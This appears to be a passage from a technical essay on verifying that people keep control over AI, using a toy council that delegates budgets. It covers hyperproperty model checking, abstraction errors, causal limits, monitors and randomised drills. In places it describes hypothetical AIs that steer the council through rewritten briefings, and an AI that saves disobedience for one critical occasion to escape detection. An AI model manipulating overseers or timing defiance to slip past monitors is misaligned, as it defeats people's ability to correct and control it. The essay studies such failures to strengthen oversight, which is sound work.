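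Beutner and Finkbeiner also tested randomly generated formulas with one to four alternations. In theory, each complementation should take exponentially more computation than the one before. In their tests, the amount barely rose from one complementation to the next, and sometimes fell, because the automata stayed much smaller than the worst case allows. These results are encouraging, but random formulas may be easier than the ones people want to check. The systems in their other tests were small. For example, the programs on which they checked a version of noninterference had between 5 and 291 states.

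Bounded model checking gives up completeness to handle larger models. It checks only the first k steps of each trace, which it encodes as a logical formula. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) extended the method to HyperLTL. For an ordinary trace property, a solver has to find one setting of true-or-false variables that makes the formula true. When a HyperLTL formula alternates quantifiers, the solver has to show that for every setting of some variables there is a suitable setting of others, which is much harder. The tool described in *HyperQB* (Hsu, Bonakdarpour and Sánchez, 2021) lets users search either for a bug, by negating the formula, or for a witness that the formula is true.

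Plain bounded checking can't settle whether the council has influence from every trace. A proof would have to show that revenue is the same on both traces forever, and a refutation would have to show that the budgets never differ. Checking k steps can't establish either. A deadline solves both problems. If the specification requires an alternative that has the same revenue for five years and a different budget in at least one of them, five steps are enough to prove or refute it.

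Neither method is always faster. Beutner and Finkbeiner tested both on finding a shortest path for a robot on a grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, the bounded tool took 168 seconds and AutoHyper took 1.5. On a 40 × 40 grid, the bounded tool had no answer after 20 minutes, while AutoHyper took 23 seconds. But on a queueing algorithm with five processes, which had a short counterexample, the bounded tool took 17 seconds and AutoHyper took 282. Beutner and Finkbeiner also found that the bounded tool had given the wrong verdict in two cases, so anyone who relies on such a tool has reason to want a certificate that someone else can check.

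Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, rebuilt AutoHyper and compared six tools on 120 published test cases on a laptop, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. One improvement avoids listing variables that never change or that can take any value from one step to the next. In the council model, only competence carries over from year to year, so this would leave four states instead of 14. On one robot-planning problem, AutoHyper took 318 seconds and OmegaHyper took 1.1.

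OmegaHyper left seven of the 120 cases undecided. It decided 37 that none of the bounded tools could, and 34 of these required proving that no witness exists, the task at which bounded checking is weakest. The bounded tools decided four cases that OmegaHyper couldn't, all involving very large models with short witnesses. The bounded tool HyperLasso can also refute some claims about infinite traces, because it looks for counterexamples that end in a loop, such as revenue staying low forever.

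No tool decided the remaining three cases. All three specifications were true, and the combined copies of the model had between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ reachable states. In the largest cases where OmegaHyper proved a "for all, there is" specification true, the combined copies had about 10¹⁴ reachable states, and the proofs took 73 and 84 seconds. Two copies of a model with 40 true-or-false variables could have about 10²⁴ states, which is much closer to the unsolved cases than to the solved ones. The number of states isn't a perfect guide to difficulty, but a model of an economy or a government would surely need more than 40 such variables.

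The comparison provides little evidence about formulas with several alternations, because only two of the 120 cases had more than one. These tools also expect models in low-level languages, as *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) points out. Someone would have to translate a description of councils and budgets into such a language before using the tools.

### Proofs by strategy

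Another approach treats "for every trace there is an alternative" as a game. One player builds the original trace a year at a time. The other builds the alternative, seeing only what the first player has done so far. If the second player has a strategy that always produces a suitable alternative, the formula is true. When the verifier supplies the strategy, a tool such as MCHyper, which handles alternation-free formulas, can check it without having to search for one. A strategy is therefore a good certificate, because others can check it much more easily even if it was hard to find.

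A formula can be true even if no such strategy exists. Suppose the council must decide in the first year whether the AI will obey it only in high-revenue years or only in low-revenue years from then on. The AI adopts A in the first year and whenever it isn't obeying. For any future course of revenue, at least one choice leads to a different budget, so the council has influence from every trace. But the second player has to choose before knowing the revenue. If she picks high-revenue years, the first player can keep revenue low forever, and vice versa.

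A *prophecy variable* fixes this by recording something about the future, as a history variable records something about the past. If it records in the first year whether revenue will be high or low in the second year, the second player can choose correctly. Prophecy variables can make the method complete, but Beutner and Finkbeiner noted in 2023 that programs could find them only for very small systems.

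The gap seems to be narrow in practice. The formula was true in 61.1% of Beutner and Finkbeiner's randomly generated cases, and strategies without prophecy proved it in 60.4%. For questions of control, the gap may even be useful. A real council doesn't know future revenue either, so a strategy's failure can show that the council's influence depends on knowledge it doesn't have.

### Checking whether a specification makes sense

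People who write specifications also want to know, before anyone builds a system, whether their requirements contradict one another. The requirements are consistent if the formula that expresses them is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one non-empty set of traces satisfies it. Checking satisfiability doesn't involve a particular model, and for hyperproperties it is harder than model checking.

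Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, showed that the difficulty of checking satisfiability depends on the order of the quantifiers. If the quantifiers are all of one kind, the problem is no harder than it is for linear temporal logic. If all the "there is" quantifiers come before the "for all" quantifiers, it is harder but still decidable. It is undecidable for formulas that begin "for all, there is", such as the one for influence from every trace.

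The reason is that such formulas can force a set of traces to be infinite. Suppose a specification requires at least one trace on which the council gets budget B exactly once and, for each such trace, another on which this happens exactly once, one year later. No finite set of traces meets both requirements. Finkbeiner and Hahn used chains of this kind to encode a puzzle about matching strings of symbols that no algorithm can solve in general.

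Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder*, proved the stronger result that no program can confirm every consistent HyperLTL specification, or every inconsistent one. For some other undecidable problems, a program can at least confirm every "yes" eventually, even if it runs forever when the answer is "no".

A committee that drafts a complicated specification for human influence therefore can't count on a tool to detect contradictions or decide whether two drafts mean the same thing. A tool can do both for specifications without alternation. For example, Finkbeiner and Hahn discuss two definitions much like the original and repaired versions of "no influence", and a program can confirm that the stricter one implies the other.

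Writers can also show that a specification is consistent by finding one small model that satisfies it. The council with the Follower AI satisfies both "always o = u" and "influence from every trace", so the two requirements are compatible. A toy model can't show that a specification is achievable in a realistic world, but writers can use one to find drafts that would rule out even the simplest obedient AI.

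### Cheaper conditions that are enough

A verifier can often avoid alternation by proving something stronger than she needs. Before AutoHyper existed, researchers did this by hand, replacing formulas that contained an alternation with stronger ones that MCHyper could check. For the council, she can specify how the AI must respond, then prove separately that the council can always give a different instruction.

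The prescribed response is o = u, an ordinary invariant. For the second part, let the *twin* of a state be the one with the same competence and mode but the other instruction and budget. The twin of (2, delegate, A, A), for example, is (2, delegate, B, B). The verifier checks three things about the Follower model:

1. The twin of every starting state is also a starting state.
2. Whenever s′ can follow s, the twin of s′ can also follow s.
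3. Whenever s′ can follow s, it can also follow the twin of s.

The last two each take one look-up per transition, or 96 in all. She can now take any trace and replace the state in one year with its twin. The result is another trace of the model, with the same competence and mode throughout but a different instruction, and therefore a different budget, in that year. This proves that the council has influence from every trace, and she didn't have to complement an automaton. In game terms, she has supplied the strategy of copying the original trace but changing one instruction.

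Checking for twins matters as much as checking that o = u. If the modeller has removed requests for B because the AI's briefings never mention it, o = u still holds but the check for twins fails.

This method rejects some systems that leave people in control. The Slow Follower, which adopts the budget the council asked for the year before, fails o = u even though the council determines every budget after the first. The verifier can handle that case by storing last year's instruction in a history variable and prescribing a different response. An AI that exercises judgement is harder to cover. If a council wants its AI to refuse an illegal budget, or to fill in details that the instruction left open, someone would have to write down an acceptable response for every instruction in every circumstance, and show that the council can still change the outcome by asking for something else.

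## What the world model must get right

A verifier's proof is about the world model, and it applies to the real council only if the model is right about whatever the proof relies on. Different specifications rely on different things. To trust an invariant, we need a model that includes everything that could happen. If the claim is that the council can take its budget back, the model must not include anything that couldn't happen.

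### A simplification that invents a way back

Dalrymple and colleagues ask modellers to over-approximate the effects of an AI and its surroundings where feasible. Suppose a modeller can't measure the council's competence precisely, so she keeps only two levels, "high" for c = 3 and "low" for c = 0, 1 and 2. With the Follower AI, the 14 states merge into eight, one for each combination of level, mode and instruction. To over-approximate, she allows a step between two merged states whenever *some* original state in the first can lead to *some* original state in the second.

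The merged model is safe for claims about all traces because it still contains every trace of the original in merged form. If o = u holds throughout the merged model, it also holds throughout the original. The only possible errors are false alarms. For example, in the original model, a council that delegates three years in a row never sets its own budget again. In the merged model it might, so a verifier couldn't prove this true claim.

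The merged model makes the opposite error for AG EF (mode = self), the formula for a permanent way back. The merged state "low, delegate, asked for A" stands for three original states, with c = 0, 1 or 2. Only a council at c = 2 can set the budget itself next year, but the merged model allows that step from the merged state, so a council with no skill left appears to have the same options as a fairly competent one. The formula is therefore true in the merged model but false in the original.

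The evening course gives the original council a real way back from c = 0, but adding it doesn't change the merged model. That model has the same eight states and 40 transitions whether or not the council can become locked in.

Nondeterminism, which lists what people might do without predicting it, has the same problem. Adding doubtful behaviours to the list strengthens a proof that the AI never overspends whatever the council does, but it can weaken a proof that the council can dismiss the AI. For example, a modeller who can't rule out that seven quarrelling members would unite within a day adds this to the list, and the verifier then finds a way to dismiss the AI that depends on their uniting.

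### May and must transitions

The standard remedy is to keep two sets of transitions in the simplified model. A *may* transition runs from one merged state to another if some original state in the first can lead to the second. A *must* transition exists only if *every* original state in the first can. According to *Abstract Model Repair* (2015), must transitions establish that something is possible and may transitions establish that something always holds, but the roles swap when refuting a claim.

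| From | May lead to | Must be able to lead to |
|---|---|---|
| High, self | The four high states | The same four |
| High, delegate | The four low states | The same four |
| Low, self | All eight states | None |
| Low, delegate | The four low states | The two low, delegated states |

"Low, self" has no must transitions because a council at c = 1 always moves to c = 2, which is low, while a council at c = 2 always moves to c = 3, which is high.

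No chain of must transitions leads from a low, delegated state back to self-rule, so the verifier can't confirm that there is a way back. She can't deny it either, because a may transition leads back to self-rule. The claim therefore gets a third truth value, *undefined*. This model can't give a more definite answer, since the evening course makes the claim true without changing either set of transitions.

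To get a definite answer, she has to separate some of the merged states. If she keeps c = 2 separate and merges only 0 and 1, the model has 12 states. No may transition now leads out of the delegated states at "0 or 1", and must transitions lead from c = 3 into them. This proves that the original council can become locked in. Verification tools often start with a coarse model like hers and split states only where the answer is undefined.

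When several parties act, a verifier who wants to show that some of them have the power to do something must not overestimate their options or underestimate anyone else's. Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) worked this out in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* for a language that can state who has a strategy for what. "The council has a strategy" is true if a strategy made only of must actions succeeds against everything that may follow, and false if even the strategies made of may actions all fail. They proved that any definite answer in the simplified model also holds in the original.

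They tested the method on processes competing for a computer's time. With nine processes, the original model had 2,817 states and about 5.9 million transitions, and the simplified one had 12 states. An existing tool took about an hour to check the original model with three processes and hit its three-hour limit with four. Checking the simplified model with nine processes took about half a minute, after 18 minutes to build it. But the test checked only that no two processes ever hold the resource at once, whatever strategies the parties use. Plain over-approximation would have been enough for that, so the timings are weak evidence of how the method performs on claims that somebody has a strategy. The method gave a definite answer on 83% of 10,000 random formulas. An expert had also chosen which states to merge, and nobody has comparable expertise about which details of a society are safe to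 ignore.

Influence from every trace needs the same care, because it holds only if an alternative trace exists. The Fair-weather AI obeys when revenue is high and adopts budget A when revenue is low. If the modeller leaves revenue out, a request for B may lead to either budget in the simplified model, so every trace seems to have an alternative with a different budget. In the real city, a council that faces low revenue forever has no such alternative.

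*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) avoids this error in a method for programs with infinitely many states. The verifier builds the alternative trace step by step, as a player in a game. It may claim that the alternative moves into a set of simplified states only if that move is possible from *every* original state that the current simplified state covers. The claim "the council gets B" fails this test because of the low-revenue years. If the verifier wins under these rules, the real program satisfies the specification.

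A model can also exaggerate people's options by letting them act on information they don't have. *HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) describes a system in which one of two subprograms has to process each secret number. One leaks information if the number is odd, and the other leaks if it is even. HyperLTL counts the system as secure because, for any series of numbers, there is a trace on which each number goes to the subprogram that won't leak it. A real scheduler has to choose the subprogram before the number arrives, so it can't avoid leaks. The paper's logic can require a strategy that works without knowing the future, but each such requirement can add a double exponential to the verification time, whereas a quantifier alternation in HyperLTL adds a single exponential.

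### When the finished system does less than its design

Engineers often work in the opposite direction, from the simple to the detailed. They write a design, prove that it has the properties they want, and then show that the design allows everything the finished system does. This process, called *refinement*, preserves trace properties but not always hyperproperties, because it can remove traces, as Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, calls the secrecy version of this problem the "refinement paradox".

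Suppose the design of the Follower lets the council ask for A or B, but the supplier delivers a system whose request form offers only A. The design allows every run of the delivered system, so the system passes as a refinement and o = u remains an invariant, even though the council has lost its influence. A stricter check that requires the system to accept every instruction the design accepts would catch this particular loss.

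The opposite mistake is to overlook details that the finished system has and the design doesn't. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from operating systems, in which one program may send messages to another but no information may flow back. In the design, a message sent to a full queue disappears. In a careless implementation, the sender gets an error message instead, and so learns something about what the receiver is doing. Both versions pass if the proof compares only the contents of the queues.

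Sun and colleagues' remedy is to match the implementation to the design step by step. Each implementation step must either change nothing an observer could notice or correspond to a design step that the security policy treats the same way. They applied this method to a leading safety standard for operating systems that keep programs apart, and found that two leaks already known from the single-processor version also exist in the multi-processor version. They then proved a corrected design secure, and found that this took not much more work than an ordinary refinement proof.

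That helps anyone who wants to show that an AI *doesn't* influence something. A council needs its influence to survive refinement, which is harder. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) presents a stronger kind of refinement that preserves hyperproperties in general. Engineers would like to prove this stronger refinement with *forward simulation*, the usual method of matching each step of the system to steps of the design. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows by example that this method fails for *hyperliveness*, the class of hyperproperties that no finite collection of finite records can refute. Influence from every trace belongs to this class. An engineer who has checked every step of an implementation against its design may therefore still have to prove separately that people keep their influence.

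### Seeing, doing and imagining

Simplification is only one source of error. A model can include every variable that matters, fit all the records, and still be wrong about what would have happened if people had acted differently.

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Seeing* covers questions about which things occur together, such as "when the council asks for B, how often does the city get B?" *Doing* covers questions about what happens if we intervene, such as "if we made the council ask for B, how often would the city get B?" *Imagining* covers questions about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as "the council asked for A and got A, but would it have got B if it had asked for B?"

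Knowing the answers at one level isn't enough to answer the questions at the next. Suppose the council always asks for A in high-revenue years and B in low-revenue years, and gets what it asks for. The Follower would produce these records, but so would an AI that ignores the council and adopts A whenever revenue is high. To tell them apart, someone has to make the council ask for B in a high-revenue year.

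Experiments have a similar limit. Consider two AIs that toss a fair coin each year and never show it to anyone:

- The *Indifferent AI* adopts A on heads and B on tails, whatever the council asks for.
- The *Capricious AI* does what the council asks on heads and the opposite on tails.

With either AI, the city gets A half the time, whether the council asks for A or B, so repeating the experiment can't distinguish the two AIs. But suppose the council asked for A this year and got it. If it had asked for B instead, the city would still have got A with the Indifferent AI, but it would have got B with the Capricious AI, because the coin must have come up heads.

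In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that almost every causal model has such gaps, meaning that the facts at one level leave some facts at the next level open. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

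The theorem means that a modeller who wants causal knowledge needs experiments or assumptions as well as records. For example, if the council let a coin decide its requests for a few years, the records of those years would show the effects of doing. Imagining would require knowing how the AI works inside. This may be easier with software than with people, because a developer who has saved the AI's random numbers can rerun the same year with a different request.

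The three phenomena need different levels, depending on exactly what we ask about them.

| Phenomenon | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Has the council's competence fallen since it began to delegate? | Seeing |
| Gradual disempowerment | Will it fall if the council adopts this new AI? | Doing |
| Lock-in | If the council tried to take its budget back, could it succeed? | Doing |
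| Counterfactual dependence | Do different requests generally lead to different budgets? | Doing |
| Counterfactual dependence | Would *this* year's budget have been different? | Imagining |

A proof about a new AI needs at least the second level, because nobody has yet seen the world with that AI in it. Influence from every trace needs more than the second level, because its formula holds everything in e fixed, and in a model with chance events e includes the coin. The formula is therefore true of the Capricious AI and false of the Indifferent one. If the coin stays hidden, no trial with the council can show which of the two models is right, so the verdict on the council's influence depends on an assumption.

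### Learned world models

People can write world models by hand for aeroplane controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can do so for the world economy or for an AI's human users. They expect machine learning to supply those models, and they allow one system to combine rigorous models of its machinery with looser models of society. Loss of control mostly concerns what the looser models describe.

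Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. It would assign probabilities to several theories, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong. They also want it to make predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or affects nothing, so that it can't gain influence through self-fulfilling predictions. But its data come from the actual world, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, a theory can fit those data perfectly and still make wrong predictions about the imagined one. Considering several theories helps only if at least one of them is right about the imagined world.

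Another possible source is a capable AI's own behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions, and that an outsider can recover this knowledge by watching which goals it pursues when offered a choice. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

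√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose n is 201, δ is 1/2 and P is 0.01. The error is then at most about 0.014, which is small for most purposes but larger than P, so the recovered model might give the transition a probability of 0. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may never need to learn about rare transitions, but a rare transition can be the council's only way back, or the only step that removes that way back.

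The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other. This assumption is standard in the mathematics of learning agents, and it rules out lock-in. In the original council model, no path leads from c = 0 back to c = 3, so the error bound doesn't apply there.

### Influence as a difference between probabilities

In a world with chance events, a specification that asks only what is possible can be far too easy to satisfy. An AI that obeys the council one year in a million leaves budget B possible every year. A more useful quantity is the difference that the request makes to the probability of the outcome:

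P(o = B, if the council is made to ask for B) − P(o = B, if the council is made to ask for A)

This *probabilistic influence* is 1 with the Follower, 0 with the Fixed AI and −1 with the Contrary AI, which always does the opposite of what the council asks. With the Fair-weather AI it is 0.5 if revenue is high half the time. It is 0 with both the Indifferent and the Capricious AI, because it is a question about doing, and experiments can't distinguish those two AIs. A specification might require an influence of at least 0.9 in every reachable state. Unlike a requirement of influence from every trace, this wouldn't depend on a guess about a hidden coin.

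Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced *HyperPCTL* in 2018 for statements of this kind. It extends a probabilistic version of computation tree logic so that one formula can compare the probabilities of events from different starting states. If the model has finitely many states and assigns a probability to everything that happens, including what people do, a program can always determine whether the formula holds.

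Few modellers would claim to know such probabilities for people. The alternative is to treat people's choices as nondeterministic and represent them with a rule called a *scheduler*. In *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020), Ábrahám, Bonakdarpour and two colleagues proved that model checking is undecidable in general when schedulers may remember the past and choose at random. It becomes decidable if each scheduler must always make the same choice in the same state. A council that delegates every other year out of habit breaks that restriction unless the state records whether it delegated last year, and real people remember far more. Dalrymple and colleagues' advice to treat people as a set of possible behaviours therefore conflicts with automatic checking of probabilistic influence.

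### Continuous quantities

Money, skill and public support vary continuously, so a verifier can't list every possible state. She can instead look for a *barrier certificate*, which serves the same purpose as an inductive invariant. It is a function of the state that is at most zero at the start, is above zero in every forbidden state, and never rises from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the system never enters a forbidden state.

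She compares traces using a function of two states at once. Suppose next year's spending is 0.8 times this year's, plus the year's revenue. Two copies of the city have the same revenue, but their councils chose first budgets one million apart. The gap between them shrinks to 0.8 million after a year, then to 0.64 million after two. The function "gap minus one million" starts at zero and never rises, which proves that the first choice never changes a year's spending by more than one million.

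That is an upper limit on influence, but control requires a lower limit. Suppose the second council can also ask for one million more than the first every year. A gap of at least one million then becomes at least 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 million the next year, so it never falls below one million. The proof is just as short, but someone must first supply the second council's rule for what to ask. This is the continuous version of proving a "for all, there is" formula by giving a strategy.

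Mahathi Anand, Vishnu Murali, Ashutosh Trivedi and Majid Zamani developed barrier certificates for hyperproperties in 2021 and demonstrated them on two physical systems. They break a complicated specification into smaller conditions, then use standard optimisation methods to search for polynomials that satisfy those conditions. The method works without dividing continuous quantities into a finite number of steps. If the search fails, the system may still satisfy the specification. The search is practical only when polynomials describe the system's behaviour, so a model of how voters lose interest in budgets would first have to be put into a suitable mathematical form.

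### Simulating both choices

When neither model checking nor a certificate is practical, a verifier can run simulations. She runs the model many times from a chosen state, makes the council ask for A in half the runs and B in the other half, and counts how often the city gets B.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of runs she needs. To estimate a probability to within d, with a chance of at most α of missing by more, it is enough to have

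n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2d²).

For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, n is about 1,060 runs for each of the two requests, or 2,120 in all. The errors in the two estimates can add up, so the difference between them is accurate to within 0.1, with at least 98% confidence. If she measures an influence of 0.95, she can conclude with that confidence that the true influence is at least 0.85. Reducing the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many runs, about 106,000 for each request.

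The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the model, a great advantage over exact methods. But the simulation needs a probability for everything, including people's behaviour, and the result applies only to the starting state she chose. Simulation is also poor at detecting rare events. If the AI disobeys once in 10,000 requests, there is a 90% chance that 1,060 runs will include no disobedience. An AI that waits for one critical occasion to disobey would almost certainly pass.

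### Thirty years of small errors

Even a very accurate model becomes unreliable over long periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that the AI meets its specification for n steps of the model. Then the AI meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 0.0001 a day, so that we expect one error about every 27 years.

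| Period | Guaranteed probability that the specification holds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% |
| 10 years | 69% |
| 30 years | 33% |
| 100 years | 3% |

For a guarantee to hold with 99% probability over 30 years, the world model's daily chance of an error would have to be below one in a million, and no model of a society comes close to that.

These figures are lower limits rather than forecasts, because most errors would be harmless and a model that over-approximates what might happen would still cover some unexpected events. But the formula requires the chance of an error to stay below ε each day, whatever has happened so far. If ε limits only the average chance for each day, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which reaches zero after 10,000 days. The chance of error may well grow. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which a model is most likely to get wrong.

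They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans with high reliability. If the world is predictable enough for the AI to do that, it should be predictable enough for people to build a good model of it. This reply is strong when the danger is a planned takeover, but much weaker for gradual disempowerment, where nobody needs to have planned or foreseen the outcome.

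The bound gives the weakest guarantees for specifications that cover long periods or compare traces. Most definitions of lock-in concern centuries, and over that time the guarantee in the table falls almost to zero. For a claim about counterfactual dependence, the model has to be right about two traces, the real one and the alternative. If errors in the two are independent, the guarantee over 30 years falls from 33% to about 11%. People can check the model against the real trace as time passes, but they can't check it against the alternative.

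A verifier can shorten the period by issuing a new certificate every year. Thirty one-year guarantees of 96% still multiply to 33%, so renewal helps only if people use it to correct the model and can still act on what they learn. It may therefore be most valuable to certify each year that the council could take its budget back within the next year. That claim depends only on the near future, and if it holds, people can still recover from errors they find later.

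## What can be observed while the system runs

People can recover only from errors that they notice. When they can't obtain a proof, or the proof depends on a doubtful world model, they can watch the real system instead. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads events as they happen and reports when those events are enough to determine whether the system meets a specification. How much a monitor can determine depends on the kind of specification.

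### Watching one run

State predicates are the easiest to monitor. One act of disobedience refutes the claim that o = u is an invariant, but fifty years of obedience wouldn't prove it, because the AI might still disobey later.

Violations of a safety property also show up in a finite stretch of one run, provided that the monitor remembers enough of the past. Some monitors go further and stop a system that is about to break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what such monitors can enforce. He considered mechanisms, such as firewalls, that watch the steps of a single run and halt it if the next step would violate the policy. These mechanisms can only enforce policies that meet three conditions:

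- The policy judges each run on its own, because the monitor doesn't see any others.
- Later steps can't make up for a forbidden beginning, because the monitor doesn't know whether those steps will happen.
- Every forbidden run breaks the policy after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets all three is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, because it may observe actions it can't prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore distinguishes the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. In the council's case, a monitor might block a delegated budget, but it can't stop skills from fading afterwards. To keep c ≥ 1, it has to block delegation when c is still 1, so its designer must already know how quickly skills fade.

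Secrecy isn't a property of single runs, but Schneider points out that engineers can still protect secrets with a monitor that enforces a stricter rule than they need, such as "never send a message after reading a file". This approach doesn't work for influence, because a system with only one possible run can obey such a rule, however strict, and still leave the council with no influence.

Enforcement can also hide a lack of influence. Suppose a monitor enforces o = u on the Fixed AI by blocking any budget the council didn't ask for. Every budget that takes effect is now one the council requested, but the council can only choose between budget A and no budget.

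Watching one run reveals even less about AG EF (mode = self), the requirement that there always be a way back. If the council takes its work back in year 8, it had a way back in the seven years before. If it never tries, the record doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. A failed attempt doesn't show that there was no way back, because a different attempt might have worked. An auditor can watch for the states that lead to locked ones, but only if a verifier has already identified those states using a world model with the right transitions.

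### Comparing several runs

Monitoring a hyperproperty requires more than one run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to do this. In *parallel* monitoring, the monitor reads a fixed number of runs side by side, one step at a time. In *sequential* monitoring, runs arrive one after another, like separate sessions with a chatbot, and there may be no limit on their number.

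A single pair of runs can refute a claim about all pairs. Suppose a critic says that a council at c = 0 has no influence, meaning that any two runs have the same budgets until something else differs between them. An auditor then finds two runs with the same revenue in the first three years but different budgets in year 3. If revenue is the only other thing that varies, the critic is wrong, and later records cannot change that.

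Even if the auditor finds no such pair, the critic may be wrong, because the next run might conflict with an earlier one. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that, when the number of runs is unlimited, observation can never confirm a "for all" claim unless the claim is trivially true. Conversely, observation can confirm "there is" claims but never refute them.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of runs. A thousand runs make 499,500 pairs. To test the critic's claim, the monitor must store which budgets went with every series of revenues it has seen. Checking some other claims takes much less memory. To check that all runs have the same budgets, the monitor can keep a single run and compare each new one with it. Finkbeiner and colleagues' tool looks for such shortcuts automatically.

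### Why influence from every trace can't be settled this way

An auditor can't tell from the runs she has seen so far whether every run has a counterpart, meaning another run with the same revenue but a different budget. A run without a counterpart might get one tomorrow, and even if every run so far has one, tomorrow's run might not.

Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers claims that every run has a partner such that some condition F holds between the two at every step. No finite set of observations can ever settle such a claim if F has the following two features, and some observations can settle it if F lacks either:

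1. Some state can't be its own partner.
2. Every state has some possible partner.

"Same revenue, different budget" has both features. No state has a different budget from itself, but for every state we can describe another with the same revenue and the other budget. If F lacked the first feature, every run could be its own partner, so the claim would be trivially true. If F lacked the second, one bad state in a single run would refute the claim, so there would be little need to compare runs. The theorem therefore covers most claims of this form that anyone would want to monitor.

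The theorem requires a different budget every year, whereas influence requires one in at least one year. The auditor faces the same difficulty in both cases, because a new run may always have a series of revenues that no other run shares.

Limiting the number of runs removes the difficulty. Suppose a council tests an AI in 50 simulated runs before buying it. Once all 50 are complete, the auditor can check whether each has a suitable partner among the other 49. But her verdict applies only to those 50 runs, and the AI may behave differently in others.

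### Combining a monitor with a model

These results assume that the monitor has no information about the system, so it must treat every continuation of a run as possible. Stucki and colleagues call this *black-box* monitoring. In *gray-box* monitoring, the monitor has an approximate model of what the system can do. They used gray-box monitoring to check a data-protection rule that a program should collect only the data it uses. The monitor records possible violations while the program runs, and a code-analysis tool then tries to decide whether each one is real. If the analysis isn't precise enough, the monitor gives no verdict.

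*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the monitor a *generator*, a function that constructs alternatives to an observed run. As with may and must transitions, the requirements on the generator depend on the verdict. The monitor needs the generator to construct every alternative the real system allows in order to show that a run has no suitable alternative, and to construct only allowed alternatives in order to show that the run has one.

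For software, a saved copy can serve as the generator. Suppose the Fair-weather AI adopts budget A in a low-revenue year, after the council asked for A. The auditor restores the copy to its state at the start of that year, asks it for B and gets A again. This shows that the request made no difference that year, as long as the copy behaves exactly like the original and the auditor has also copied everything else that affects the budget. For example, if the supplier runs an override on a separate machine, the copied AI might produce B even though the city would have got A.

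### Enforcing independence with copies

Running several copies of a program can also enforce a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe *secure multi-execution*, in which one copy runs for each level of security clearance. Whenever the copy for ordinary users tries to read a secret, it receives a default value instead. Its output therefore can't depend on the secret, even if the program is badly written.

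The Watchful AI rewrites its briefings when the members begin to favour budget B. The council could use the same idea here by taking its briefings from a copy of the AI that receives a blank page instead of the members' debate. That copy can't adjust its briefings in response to the debate to steer the members, although it might still leave out budget B every time.

Although copies can remove an unwanted dependence, they can't create one that people want. The Fixed AI adopts A whichever instruction it receives, so a hundred copies of it would also adopt A.

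### Comparing similar cases

If the council asked for A this year, an auditor can rerun the software with a request for B, but nobody can see how officials, voters and the AI together would have responded to it. Any evidence about that has to come from other cases.

She might compare two cities with the same AI and the same revenue, where one asked for A and got A, and the other asked for B and got B. This doesn't prove influence, because the supplier might have set the AI to adopt A in the first city and B in the second, then used briefings to persuade each council to ask for what it was going to get. The comparison treats the two cities as two runs of one system, which is correct only if nothing else that affects the budget differs between them. Comparing one city's requests in different years avoids the differences between cities, but the supplier may have updated the AI in the meantime.

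### Randomised drills

A council can avoid much of this problem by choosing some of its instructions at random. In each drill, a clerk tosses a coin to decide whether the council asks for A or B, and an auditor checks what happens. If the outcome doesn't depend on the request, the two match half the time on average, and the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024, whatever the AI does. Unlike a simulation, a drill tests the real system and doesn't need a model of how people behave.

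Drills measure dependence, but only on average, so they can't establish whether this year's budget would have been different. An auditor also needs about 300 drills without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that an AI disobeys less than 1% of the time, even if the rate never changes. With one budget a year, that would take about 300 years. The council could instead run drills on smaller decisions, such as library opening hours, but it would have to assume that the AI treats large decisions the same way.

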